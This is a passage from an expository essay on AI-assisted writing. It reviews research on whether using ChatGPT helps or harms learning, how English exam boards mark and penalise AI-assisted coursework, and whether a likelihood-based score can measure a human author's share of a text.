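|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
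| (People who never had AI) | | 77% |

People who had access to the AI but ignored it solved 89% of the problems at the end, compared with 77% for people who never had AI, though both groups had worked through the earlier problems unaided. The AI can't have caused this difference, because neither group used it. The most likely explanation is that people who ignore an offer of ready-made answers are more able or more determined than average. This difference didn't show up on three easy problems at the start of the trial, where all the groups did about equally well.

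If existing differences between people can explain a gap of 12 percentage points, they can also explain the 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers. Liu and colleagues accept that comparing these two groups doesn't prove cause. Their comparison of people with and without AI does support a causal conclusion, because they assigned access to AI at random.

### Help after a first draft

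In the Middlebury experiment, students had AI from the start. Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked at help that comes later in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*. They gave 117 university students, all writing in English as a second language, two hours to read about three topics in education and write an essay on what education might be like in 2035. The students all drafted alone, then had an hour to revise.

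For that hour, the researchers randomly divided them into four groups. One group had ChatGPT, one could chat online with an expert in academic writing, one had checking software that commented on spelling, style and structure, and one had no extra help. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to give advice and not to write the essay, but they noticed some students pasting in its example sentences.

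The students with ChatGPT improved their essays by about two marks more than any other group, including the one with the human expert. The researchers also tested everyone's knowledge of AI in education before and after, and then their ability to apply it to AI in healthcare. The groups did not differ detectably on either test.

ChatGPT improved the essays, but the students who used it did no better on the tests, and neither did the students who had help from a human expert. These results do not show that ChatGPT taught the students nothing, just as they do not show that writing teachers are useless. All the students had already spent two hours reading and drafting by themselves, so they had probably learned most of what the task could teach them before any help arrived. The tests were also multiple-choice, so they could not show whether a student had got better at building an argument.

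The groups were also too small to settle the question. As a rule of thumb, researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations need about

*n* = 16 ÷ *d*²

people in each group. Fan and colleagues had 35 students with ChatGPT and 30 without help. Putting 32 into the formula gives *d* = 0.7, so they could reliably have detected only a very large difference. The gains at Middlebury were between 0.2 and 0.3. An effect of that size, in either direction, could easily have gone unnoticed, so the two experiments do not contradict each other.

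Fan and colleagues have stronger evidence about what the students did, because they recorded clicks and keystrokes during the revision. Students with ChatGPT tended to go back and forth between the chatbot and their text, while students with the human expert more often went back to the readings between changes. The researchers call the first habit "metacognitive laziness", meaning that students leave the AI to plan and check their work, but they admit that they had no established way to measure it.

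### What writers remember

The most widely discussed study of AI and essay writing is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and seven colleagues. They asked 54 people to write essays in three sessions while EEG sensors on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine, and a third wrote unaided. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt least that the essays were theirs, and were worst at quoting from them afterwards. Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT users build up "cognitive debt", saving effort now but thinking less well later.

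The researchers' evidence of a later disadvantage comes from a fourth session, which only 18 people attended. In that session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they wrote without it, according to the summary in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). This is the only part of the study in which the researchers took the AI away from people who had used it, and it compares two very small groups.

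Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, praise the original researchers for starting the work but list many problems. They estimate that the design needed about 159 participants. In the fourth session, everyone wrote on a topic they had already written about, but with a different tool, so the effect of changing tools can't be separated from the effect of practice. The study's results section also reports that the former ChatGPT users quoted their fourth essay more accurately than the other group, while its discussion section reports the opposite.

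Stanković and colleagues also question what the measurements mean. Weaker connections between brain regions may reflect lower motivation or a change of strategy rather than less thinking. Quoting a sentence is a poor test of understanding, and people who pasted a sentence in had little reason to memorise it. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked people about the arguments in their essays, which would have been a better test, but did not report the results.

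People who had used a search engine quoted from their essays as accurately as people who had written unaided. Stanković and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that cognitive debt grows with reliance on tools. But the result fits quite well with the argument about how work is divided between writer and tool, because a search engine finds material and leaves the user to write the essay.

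ScienceAlert's *Study finds ChatGPT may help you learn faster but there's a catch* describes an experiment by André Barcaui of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro on how much students remember. He gave 120 university students an assignment about artificial intelligence and let half of them use ChatGPT. In a surprise test 45 days later, the students who had used ChatGPT scored 5.75 out of 10 on average, and the others scored 6.85.

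That is a loss of 11 percentage points, measured more than six weeks later, among students who were free to use ChatGPT however they liked. The Middlebury students had a gain of about four points after one week, which was already almost half what it had been on the first test. The passage of time alone can't explain the difference, because a gain that faded completely would leave no effect rather than a loss.

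### Why the results conflict

One likely reason is study time. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes. By contrast, Dolan's *ChatGPT acts as a "cognitive crutch" that weakens memory, new research suggests* (2026) reports that in Barcaui's experiment, AI seemed to speed up early learning and weaken the deeper processing that makes knowledge last. If students with ChatGPT finish sooner and stop, they may remember less simply because they studied less.

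Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary-school students that fits this account. The students who lost marks in exams after using AI were mostly those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students scored the same. Students chose how fast to work, so this evidence is correlational, like the comparison of augmentation and automation users, but it comes from real homework.

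Time can't be the whole explanation, because losses appeared within fifteen minutes in the Liu trials. The AI in those trials had the finished solution to every problem, while the Middlebury students had to ask about a subject they did not know and then write about it. A student can copy the answer to a fraction problem without reading the steps, but to get help with carbon capture she has to read at least a little of what the chatbot tells her.

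Experiments with nearly the same design can also disagree. At European University Cyprus, dental students completed an assignment on radiation biology, some with ChatGPT and some with an ordinary literature search. Seventy of them then took a surprise exam without help, and the ChatGPT group scored about half a standard deviation higher. Barcaui also gave an assignment and a surprise test, and found the opposite. His test came after 45 days, and the subjects and students were different, but nobody has shown which of these differences matters.

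Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 experiments in which students learned with or without AI and then took a test without it. On average, students who had learned with AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. Most of the experiments covered subjects such as medicine, mathematics or programming, and none tested essays. The pool does not include Barcaui's experiment, or the Liu trials, whose participants were not students. The average therefore supports the claim that AI can help people learn, but it is weak evidence about what they learn when AI writes for them.

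Across studies, people nearly always do better while they have the AI, but that improvement does not reliably predict how they will do without it. At Middlebury, the automation users wrote the best essays in the first week, but a week later they did no better than students who had never had AI. In studies that looked at how people used AI, those who had it do the work usually did worse afterwards than those who had it explain. This pattern appears in essays, fractions and programming, but the participants chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people who made each choice.

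### Beginners and experts

How much skill people retain when they stop using AI may also depend on what they already know. Contractor and Reyes report that Autor and colleagues (2026) gave patent lawyers an AI assistant that drafted text. Senior lawyers later did better on work without the assistant, but junior lawyers did not.

A possible reason is that a senior lawyer can compare a draft with what she would have written, so she can notice and remember a better way to describe an invention. A junior lawyer may see only a competent paragraph. This applies Fourie's point about choosing among versions to learning. If the explanation is right, people who need the assistant less would learn more from its drafts.

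The evidence for a general rule is mixed, however. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study in which adults with less education kept some of the gains from AI when they did a follow-up task without it. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, professional programmers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who learned it without AI. They were experts in programming but beginners with that library. Fan therefore treats expertise as specific to a subject, so the same person can be an expert in one task and a beginner in the next.

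Most students are beginners at the kinds of writing they are assigned, which is why teachers assign them. If the finding about patent lawyers also holds for students, the senior lawyers' improvement is a poor reason to give first-year students an AI that drafts.

### Has anyone randomised the step?

To find out which part of the writing matters for learning, researchers would have to randomly assign which step the AI does. The closest experiments steer people towards one way of using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six. In one, the AI withheld answers; in another, it was given the role of tutor; in a third, learners had to follow a sequence of prompts; in two, they got written advice on using the AI well; and in the last, they had to take notes.

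Steering people towards augmentation raised their later test scores in four of the six experiments, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. Students whose AI acted as a tutor did no better than those using plain ChatGPT. Written advice worked in one experiment, but in the other, students pasted fewer questions into the chatbot and got no better marks in the exam. Because students were assigned each kind of help at random, the gains can't come from keener students choosing better habits. These gains are the best evidence that the way people use AI affects what they learn. But none of the six experiments had the AI do one step of an essay, such as the outline, while the student did the rest.

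Fan's survey reaches a similar conclusion from a partly different set of studies. In three of them, researchers assigned the type of help at random. In one, 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback during a semester. Those who got direct suggestions were much more likely to revise their work than those who got only questions to reflect on, and those who got both were the most likely to revise. In another, 968 adults practised responding to people with empathy while an AI commented on their attempts, and they improved by almost one standard deviation. In that study the person did the task and the AI commented on it, which is the reverse of a student checking an AI's draft.

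Fan says researchers did not control who did which part of the thinking in any of the studies. Assigning a tool does not determine this, because one student can ask an AI tutor for hint after hint until it has practically given her the answer, while another can get a full answer and go through it line by line. Researchers have to read the conversations to see how students used the help.

An experiment on the abolition essay could compare four groups of students. Students in the first group get an AI outline and write the essay themselves. Those in the second make their own outline and have AI write the prose. Those in the third write both the outline and the prose, then have AI correct the grammar. Those in the fourth work without AI. All of them spend the same amount of time, and the researchers read the logs to check that students did the parts assigned to them. A week later, and again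 at the end of term, everyone writes an unaided essay on a different historical cause.

This would need about 1,600 students, more than seven times as many as Contractor and Reyes had. By the rule of thumb, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the later gain at Middlebury, takes 16 ÷ 0.2² = 400 students in each of the four groups. Fan also recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 and samples in the thousands.

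The most valuable comparison would be between students who had AI write the outline and students who had it write the prose. If the prose group later did as well as students who worked alone, defenders of AI drafting could say that a student loses little by having AI write the sentences once she has worked out her argument. If the prose group did worse, that would be the classroom evidence now missing for Galbraith and Baaijen's claim that writers find out what they think by producing sentences. If the outline group did as well as everyone else, the people who worry most about who supplies the thesis would have to explain why it had made no difference.

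## How do exam boards mark work that AI helped to write?

Students already hand in essays in which AI did one of the steps, and exam boards have to mark them. In England these are mostly coursework, which the boards call non-examination assessment. Students do it over several weeks, often partly at home, and it counts towards their GCSEs or their A levels, the exams that many students take at about eighteen. Little coursework remains, and *Scrapping essays over AI fears 'never off the table', says Ofqual boss* (Booth, 2026) reports that the regulator worries most about the long essays that make up 20% of A levels in history and English.

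### Marks only for what the student did

The boards share one set of rules, *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), from their joint body, JCQ. JCQ last revised the rules in April 2025 and still refers schools to them in its *Instructions for conducting non-examination assessments* (2026), which took effect in September.

In many subjects, students may use AI for research and planning. They must name the tool, give the date, explain how they used it, and hand in a copy of their prompts and the AI's answers. It is malpractice to hide AI use and submit work that is not one's own. Students who declare their AI use break no rules, but they earn no credit for any marking criterion they did not meet independently.

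These rules deal separately with the complaints about credit and evidence. The declaration addresses credit by showing the marker who did what. The marker then has to judge the evidence by deciding how much of the mark scheme the student's own work covers.

### A history essay, criterion by criterion

JCQ illustrates this with an A level History essay marked under the rules of Pearson, one of the boards. The student has declared the AI use and attached the prompts and output. The teacher judges that the essay belongs in the top band (22 to 24 marks) of Level 3 (17 to 24 marks). But the student relied entirely on AI for the section comparing three historical works. The table groups what the mark scheme expects of a Level 3 essay.

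| What a Level 3 essay does | Who did it here | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Finds and cites relevant material and uses it to show understanding | Student | Yes |
| Reaches a judgement and relates it to views found in the reading | Student | Yes |
| Explains key points in three chosen works, and how and why they differ | AI | No |
| Tries to set standards for judging the arguments in those works | Student | Yes |
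| Shows mostly accurate knowledge in an organised answer | Student | Yes |

The teacher moves the essay down to the middle band and gives it 20, so the student loses two to four marks, or 9% to 17% of what the essay would otherwise have earned.

That may be too generous. A student has to understand what three works argue and where they disagree before judging their arguments. If AI worked that out, the student's own evaluation in the next row depends on the AI's analysis, yet the evaluation earns full credit. The middle band is also meant for essays that are less convincing in some respects, whereas this student showed no independent ability in one of those respects.

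The same rule can lower a student's result much more under a different mark scheme. In JCQ's other example, a student on a BTEC business course, a vocational qualification, meets every criterion for a Distinction but relies on AI to discuss how a company might react to future changes. A Distinction requires every criterion, so the student drops a whole grade to a Merit because of one AI-written passage, while the history student loses only a few marks.

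In both examples the AI's work sits in one section, so the marker can find and discount it. An essay built on an AI outline would be much harder to mark. AI supplied the thesis and the order of points for Leila's essay on abolition, so its contribution ran through every paragraph. A marker applying the rule strictly would have to withhold credit for judgement and organisation, and then decide whether her evidence counted as hers, since the AI had suggested which events to mention.

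### Is asking ChatGPT like asking a teacher?

JCQ also describes real malpractice cases, including one in which a moderator noticed missing references in coursework for Cambridge Nationals in Enterprise and Marketing. Two students had used AI for parts of their work. One explained that they had not understood some of the questions and had found their teacher's help "too infrequent". This student thought asking ChatGPT specific questions was no different from asking a teacher for advice. The board gave both students zero for the parts of the course that the AI had affected.

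JCQ also limits what teachers can do, so the comparison with a teacher, though reasonable, doesn't help the student much. Under JCQ's coursework instructions, teachers can usually comment on a draft in general terms and let the student revise it. If they give detailed advice on how to meet the criteria, or improve the content themselves, they must record the help and allow for it in the mark. They must not supply outlines or paragraph headings for the task. In A level Geography they cannot offer a choice of titles, because the student has to define the question.

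JCQ applies the same idea to group work. Students can often research together, but each must draw their own conclusions and gets an individual mark. So exam boards were tracking who had contributed what before students had chatbots.

A teacher who had written the business student's financial analysis would have broken the rules too. In summer 2025 the boards penalised staff in 465 cases, about 60 of them for improper help to students, according to Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025).

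So a useful test is whether a teacher could have given the same help. ChatGPT can explain what a profit margin is, as any teacher would, but it should not write the explanation that the student hands in for marks. By this test, Leila's outline would not be allowed, since no teacher could have given it to her.

In practice, a teacher who gives too much help knows the rules and can record the help they gave, while a student who gets too much help from a chatbot has to notice and report it alone. The business students' school had taught them about plagiarism without mentioning AI, so they had less reason to think they needed to report its help.

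### The art student and DeepL

The hardest case to reconcile with the argument about distribution is from A level Art and Design. A student researched in their first language and used DeepL, an AI translation tool, to translate the material into English for a sketchbook. Their school estimated that AI had influenced 98% of the content. The student had not acknowledged DeepL and had signed a declaration that the work was their own. The board gave them zero for the whole component.

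JCQ argues that the translation made it unclear which ideas and knowledge were the student's own, but that depends on what the student translated. If they translated their own notes, the ideas were still theirs and DeepL supplied the English wording. If they translated somebody else's article, the ideas were not theirs, but that would also have been true if they had used a paper dictionary. Either way, DeepL did not choose the subject, form a view of it or make the drawings, and the 98% estimate is weak evidence of who did.

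The other cases involved more of the thinking, and in some of them the student lost less:

| Case | What AI did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise and Marketing, two students | Explained business terms and analysed finances | Zero for the affected parts |
| Criminology | Wrote one section of the student's notes, which the student copied out in a supervised assessment | Lost the marks for one section, and so failed the qualification |
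| A level History, student B | Improved the student's work and wrote new content | Lost all coursework marks |
| A level History, student A | Wrote a "guideline", which the student said they had submitted by mistake | Disqualified from the A level |
| A level Art and Design | Translated research material | Zero for the component |

None of these students had properly declared the AI use, and a penalty for malpractice also punishes dishonesty and deters other students. The art student's school had warned its students about AI several times, which may explain why the board treated this case more harshly than the business one. But JCQ confusingly reports both that the student knew the translation was against the rules and that they did not realise DeepL used AI.

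The argument about distribution supports giving no marks for whatever the board couldn't be sure the student had done, which might be the written notes, and marking the artwork as usual. It doesn't support a zero for the whole component, so only the false declaration can justify the rest of the penalty. If the student had declared DeepL, a marker following the logic of the history example should have taken off few marks, because A level Art mostly isn't a test of English.

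JCQ now bars students from using AI translation tools to generate coursework, though it allows spelling and grammar checks, which they would normally have to switch off in an exam. This is clearer than the rule that caught the art student, but it puts students who think in another language at a disadvantage. A Polish student has to find the English alone, while an English-speaking student who can't spell but knows no more about Rembrandt gets help with their wording.

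### What the penalty figures count

Ofqual's *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026), which the regulator wrote for headteachers about AI and coursework, makes penalties like these sound common. It warns that students who pass off AI work as their own are cheating, then reports that in 2025 students lost a whole GCSE or A level in 1,125 cases and lost marks in nearly 2,000. A headteacher could easily conclude that boards had penalised some 3,000 students for using AI.

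The figures cover malpractice of every kind. Of the 5,025 student cases in summer 2025, 44.3% involved phones or similar devices, and only 100, or 2.0%, involved plagiarism with AI, up from 85 the year before. Ofqual's statistics show about 125 cases of plagiarism of all kinds, a fifth of which led to the most severe penalty, the loss of a qualification. That is roughly 25 cases, with or without AI, compared with the 1,125 in the briefing pack. A few days earlier, Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisation chief executives about malpractice* (2026) had correctly used the same numbers to describe malpractice in general.

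The figure of 100 is almost certainly far below the true number of students who misused AI, because it counts only cases that a board proved and penalised. When a teacher spots AI text before the student has signed the declaration, the school deals with it and need not tell the board, so these cases never reach the statistics. Ofqual accepts in the letter that few cases are detected while teachers worry about the real extent of misuse. Nobody has a good estimate of the true number.

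### What the assessment is meant to measure

Ofqual's advice note *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (April 2026) focuses more on assessment design than on catching students. It advises exam boards to consider how easily AI could do each assessment, and whether a change intended to keep AI out would undermine what the assessment is meant to test. The note explains existing duties and adds no new ones.

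Long written answers, computer code and digital images are easier for AI to produce than a live performance or a physical object. Students have more opportunity to use AI when they work unsupervised for weeks, and more reason to when the work counts for a lot. Ofqual adds that very low stakes can also be a problem, because students may think using AI on a minor task does no harm.

Ofqual also accepts that using AI may be part of what an assessment is meant to test. If a marketing course assesses whether students can use AI to draft an advertisement and then improve it, banning AI would make the assessment pointless. The board should instead set out how students can use AI and record that use, and protect the parts of the course where AI would do the work being tested. Similarly, the College Board requires a graphing calculator for some AP Calculus questions and forbids it for others.

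This is close to what defenders of the calculator comparison want, but it also requires them to name the skill that an assessment would stop testing. To allow AI in a history essay, an exam board would have to say that history students no longer need to show that they can build an argument themselves, or else test this elsewhere in the course. The fact that AI is now an ordinary tool would not be enough.

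### AI text as a quotation

The International Baccalaureate (IB) accepts the comparison with calculators. It won't ban AI, because it considers bans an ineffective response to innovation, but it does not regard work that AI produced, "even only in part", as the student's own. Students must credit the software where they use its text and list it in the bibliography. An essay made up mostly of AI text earns few marks, if any, just like an essay made up mostly of quotations.

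The IB's comparison of AI with calculators is about how common the tools will become. Its rule on marks treats AI like a book that somebody else wrote, so students have to cite it, although they don't cite calculators. The two are consistent, but a student who remembers only the comparison could easily break the rule.

Treating AI text as a quotation shows a marker which sentences came from AI, but it works badly for ideas. Leila wrote every word of the essay that she based on an AI outline, so she had nothing to put in quotation marks. She would need to say instead that the thesis and the order came from AI, and the marker would still have the difficulty of judging an influence that runs through the whole essay. Quoting a chatbot also adds no authority to an argument, whereas quoting a historian can, because the historian has studied the evidence. JCQ therefore requires students to acknowledge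 the sources behind an AI answer as well as the answer.

### Two versions of one assignment

Rules about marking only apply after the student has finished. Teachers can also set the work so that less of the thinking goes to the AI in the first place. Voinea and colleagues compare two versions of the same essay assignment, stage by stage:

| Stage | Version that invites automation | Version that keeps the student involved |
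|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | A standard 1,500-word essay with no guidance on AI | Students can use AI to explore ideas but not to generate the essay |
| Choosing a direction | No plan required | A short plan or "thinking log" explains the chosen angle and how AI influenced it |
| Developing the argument | Marks for structure and fluency | Marks for reasoning, including why the student used or rejected AI suggestions; students write key sections themselves |
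| Checking claims | No warning about invented references | Students check at least one claim or source and record how |
| After handing in | Nothing | A short discussion or written reflection |

In the first version, a student could give the question on abolition to an AI, tidy the result and do well, because the marks go to qualities that AI can easily produce. In the second, she has to explain her choices at each stage. The changes to the marking probably matter most, since students tend to work for marks.

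However, most of the safeguards in the second version are pieces of writing, which AI can also produce. A student can ask AI for an essay and then for a log of how she supposedly wrote it, including two suggestions she considered and rejected. Voinea and colleagues describe the designs but did not test them. The experiments that steered people towards better use of AI give some support to this kind of approach, but written advice alone had mixed results.

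In the second version, the student also sees the AI's suggestions before she has made a plan, so she may end up justifying an angle that came from the AI. Elsewhere in the article, Voinea and colleagues recommend requiring outlines or drafts before students use AI, and marking the process as well as the finished essay. That order seems better, and it gives the teacher an outline or draft to compare with the final essay. It also resembles Fourie's advice to write down a claim and evidence before asking for prose.

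### Drafts, supervised writing and questions

JCQ recommends several ways to check that work is the student's own. Teachers can look at intermediate stages to see whether the final essay continues from them, have students do enough of the work in class, and talk with them briefly about it. Times Higher Education's *Assessing students’ academic writing when AI can produce a first draft* (2026) similarly advises universities to have students show more of their writing and judgement.

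Of these, supervised writing gives the best evidence about who wrote the sentences, but it doesn't show who did the planning. The criminology student in the table of cases worked under supervision, but the course let students bring in a folder of general notes, and this student copied out, word for word, a section that AI had written. To an invigilator, the student would have appeared to be writing from legitimate notes. In formally supervised sessions, JCQ stops students from adding to their notes between sittings, but this doesn't help if AI wrote the notes before the first sitting.

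Supervision can also fail through simple mistakes. One student typed a GCSE Religious Studies exam on a computer that still had internet access because staff had set it up wrongly. The examiner noticed American spellings and unusually sophisticated ideas, and the board concluded that the student had used AI. The student denied this but eventually lost all the marks for several components.

By talking to students about their work, teachers can find out about thinking that supervision misses. If Leila hands in an essay claiming that petitions led to abolition, her teacher can ask why Parliament took fifteen years to act after the largest campaign. If she has thought about the problem, she will have something to say, even if it's hesitant, but the question may be new to her if she has only tidied an AI's paragraphs.

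A good answer wouldn't prove that the thesis was hers, because she could have studied the AI's argument until she understood it. Whether that matters depends on the complaint about AI help. She would have learned some history, and the mark would be fair evidence that she understands the argument but poor evidence that she can come up with one.

### Time, fairness and research skills

Teachers have little time for all this. In *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026), Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, describes teachers checking coursework for unfamiliar style, unexpected quality and excessive length, then having to decide when a suspicion is strong enough to report. For a teacher with 25 students, reading one draft from each for twenty minutes and talking to each for ten adds more than twelve hours of work. Ofqual warns that moderators, who check teachers' marking,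 could also spend so much time spotting AI that they neglect their other work.

The signs that teachers look for are unfair to some honest students. A student who has learned to write a good paragraph will show the unexpected improvement that raises suspicion. Detection software has similar problems. JCQ notes that its accuracy depends on several things, including how well the student knows English. It recommends using more than one program and treating the results as part of the evidence, though a second program would not help much if it made the same mistake about the same student.

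Honest students can also lose out by declaring what they did. Suppose the history essay is worth 24 marks if the student hides the AI section and 20 if they declare it, and that a student who gets caught loses everything. Hiding it would earn more on average whenever the chance of being caught, *p*, satisfied

24 × (1 − *p*) > 20

which means any chance below one in six. The threshold would be lower if the board disqualified the student from the whole A level, and most students have better reasons for honesty than arithmetic. But the calculation shows why a rule that depends on declarations also needs a reasonable chance of detection. Boards are putting more weight on declarations all the same. Pearson has added an AI declaration to the forms that accompany English coursework, and will treat the use of old forms as malpractice from summer 2027.

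Voinea and colleagues expect well-resourced schools to adopt safeguards such as teacher training, drafts and critique, while poorer schools use AI mainly to save time. They think students from poorer families, students working in a second language and disabled students are most at risk of losing out.

Taking away the internet would make cheating in coursework harder, but Ofqual points out that students could then no longer show the full range of research skills. JCQ also suggests setting topical tasks that AI models trained on older material would struggle with. That advice quickly became outdated, because students can now give an AI system the task sheet and have it search the web.

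Bauckham has been reluctant to give up on coursework. He told a conference that he had heard warnings against the "easy option" of removing it, and that he did not want to lose a powerful learning experience for many young people, as Schools Week reported in March 2026. But he later promised "far, far more scrutiny" of written coursework in reformed qualifications (Dyson, 2026, *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*). On 18 November, in Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), he announced that Ofqual would soon propose changes to coursework in A level History and the three A levels in English. He gave no details and invited the boards to send ideas before any formal consultation.

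Replacing the essays with another exam would be simple and would make the marks more trustworthy. But JCQ reminds schools that regulators allow coursework only where it is the only valid way to assess essential knowledge and skills. If the history essay met that test, an exam can't fully replace it. A student with two hours and no library can show that she can argue, but not that she can find three historians who disagree, read them at length and change her mind. Ofqual could keep the research and have students write up the results under supervision, then discuss how they reached their conclusions. That would protect more of the thinking than an exam alone, but it would take more of teachers' time, which somebody would have to fund.

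## Can the human share of a text be measured?

Exam boards judge AI-assisted work criterion by criterion, so a teacher has to work out which parts of the thinking the student did. A single figure would be quicker. If software could show that a text was 70% its author's own work, a school could set a minimum and a publisher could print the figure beside the author's name.

Counting the words a student typed gives her no credit for ideas that she had AI put into words, so researchers have looked for a measure based on content instead of typing.

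### How much of the text the prompt predicts

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability an LLM gives to each fragment of a text, based on what came before it. Researchers can run the model over a finished text and add up how surprising each fragment was. A fragment with a probability of one half counts as one bit of surprise, one with a probability of one eighth counts as three bits, and one that was almost certain counts as nearly none. The total for a text *y* is written *I*(*y*).

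They then run the model over the same text again, this time with the person's prompt, *x*, in front of it. The text is usually less surprising now, because the prompt gives away some of what is coming. The amount of surprise that the prompt removes is *I*(*x*; *y*), and the human share is

*φ* = *I*(*x*; *y*) ÷ *I*(*y*)

Suppose a short passage about abolition contains 500 bits of surprise. If the student typed only a title, and 425 bits remain when the model is given that title, the title removed 75 bits and *φ* is 75 ÷ 500 = 0.15. If she pasted in a full draft and asked for a polish, perhaps only 100 bits remain, and *φ* is 0.80. This measure is much fairer to her than counting typed words.

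Now suppose she typed one sentence saying that petitions had made abolition popular by 1792, but that it became law only after a partial ban passed as a war measure. This is the only original idea in the passage, and the AI added the background, examples and links. Her sentence might leave 440 bits, so *φ* would be 0.12, which is less than she got for the title. Her idea decides what the passage argues, but it helps the model guess only a few of the words.

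These figures are invented, and real scores are higher. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, repeated the calculation on 30 news articles with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The average score was 0.85 when the prompt contained a full draft, 0.71 for a summary, 0.54 for a title and 0.49 for a subject of two to four words. A score of 0.5 therefore does not mean that the person did half the work. A few words probably remove so much surprise because, without them, the model has no information about the article's topic.

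### What the tests showed

Xie and colleagues tested the measure on research abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems, 2,000 of each. They had AI polish each text, or write a new one from a summary, a title or (except for poems) a subject. Scores generally fell in that order. Asking for a longer text from the same title also lowered the score, as it should, because the title then accounted for less of the text. Telling the AI to use rare words or to imitate human writing barely changed the scores.

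They also compared the scores with human judgements. Three annotators looked at 1,500 pairs of texts, along with the prompts that had produced them, and chose the text in each pair that they judged to have the higher human contribution. The majority choice agreed with the scores in 95.93% of the pairs. But the researchers included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, to avoid ambiguous comparisons, and most of the disagreements came from pairs that differed by less than 0.2. The result is therefore not good evidence that the measure works on close cases, as a teacher with a borderline essay would need it to.

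The annotators' instructions also defined human contribution as the information in the person's input relative to the total information in the output. The annotators' agreement therefore supports the claim that *φ* measures what the researchers meant by contribution, but it is weaker evidence that teachers or readers mean the same thing. In one example, annotators compared a poem about a mother watching her son die with a patent abstract for a woven stent. Each came from a summary of a few sentences, which GPT-3.5 had written to stand in for the human input.

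Xie and colleagues accept that their measure should not be equated with creativity or authorship. They also offer a version for texts whose prompt is unknown, which uses only the surprise in the text to estimate the minimum a person must have contributed. On human and AI texts from four collections, this version ranked a random human text above a random AI text 96% to 99% of the time. It would probably give a high score even to the essay that Leila wrote from an AI outline.

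### Codes, quotations and borrowed prompts

Amin and colleagues found an easy way to raise the score. They asked models to write news articles from titles and to include eight made-up codes, such as PX-7A9-A11, that added nothing to the news. A random code is almost impossible to predict without the prompt and almost certain with it, so nearly all of its surprise counts as the person's contribution. With Llama, the average score rose from 0.55 to 0.75, above the 0.71 for articles written from a summary of the key ideas.

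They then scored the same padded articles again, hiding the codes from the scoring model. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the articles averaged 0.85 when the model saw the whole prompt and 0.15 when it saw the prompt without the codes.

This happens because *φ* is a weighted average of the scores for each part of the text, and the more surprising a part is, the more weight it gets. Suppose the body of an article has 400 units of surprise and scores 0.40, and a list of codes adds another 100 units and scores 0.95. The whole article then scores

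0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51

The importance of each part to the argument has no effect on the result.

Nobody would hand in a history essay full of codes, and subtler tricks worked less well. Requiring two particular words raised the score by only about three points out of 100. But Amin and colleagues point out that names, quotations and technical terms have the same effect as codes. If Leila pastes a long quotation from an obscure petition into her prompt, her score will rise. She would deserve the higher score if she had found the petition in an archive and seen why it mattered, but it would rise just as much if another chatbot had found the petition for her.

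A better formula couldn't solve this last problem. Suppose a chat record contains a full draft followed by a request to polish it. If Leila wrote the draft, her share might be 0.80. If she pasted it in from another AI system, her share is close to zero. The record is identical in both cases, so any figure must be wrong by at least about 0.40 in one of them. Amin and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every method that uses only the recorded prompt and the finished text. A better model might be right on average by estimating which case is more common among students, but it couldn't determine what Leila did.

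### How much credit people give AI

People can take into account things that a formula ignores. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, surveyed 155 employees of their own company, IBM. The participants imagined writing something for work with help from a partner, which was an AI system for 77 of them and a colleague for the other 78. For each kind of help, they rated authorship on a seven-point scale, from being the sole author themselves to the partner being the sole author. The table gives the level of credit that matches the average rating.

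| What the partner did | Credit for an AI partner | Credit for a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | None | Acknowledgement |
| Revised tone and style | Acknowledgement | Secondary author |
| Added new ideas | Secondary author | Secondary author |
| Wrote about half of the text | Secondary author | Equal author |
| Turned the writer's notes into a cohesive text | Equal author | Equal author |
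| Wrote all of the text | Primary author | Sole author |

AI got less credit than a colleague for the same work in nearly every case. It averaged slightly more credit only when it offered advice or a complete text without being asked, and those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

On this scale, giving less credit to the partner means giving more to the writer, so a person who asks AI for a whole text tends to claim more of it than someone who asks a colleague. Participants explained that a human starts the project, takes responsibility for the result and decides what to publish, and that a colleague's effort deserves recognition. One thought the point of attribution was to decide who gets paid. These reasons concern fairness and responsibility, so the lower ratings for AI don't show that people thought it had done less of the thinking.

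The survey offers some evidence against the calculator comparison. Correcting spelling and grammar was the only kind of AI help that participants thought deserved no credit. One wrote that if Microsoft's spell check or Grammarly could do something, "then it's not really a contribution". Participants gave AI much more credit for supplying ideas or prose.

But participants gave it more credit for turning notes into prose than for adding new ideas, which is a problem for the view that the thesis matters more than the wording. The survey question didn't say how many ideas the partner had added or how important they were, so participants may have imagined minor ones. The sample may also be unlike most writers, since almost a third developed, designed or studied generative AI in their jobs.

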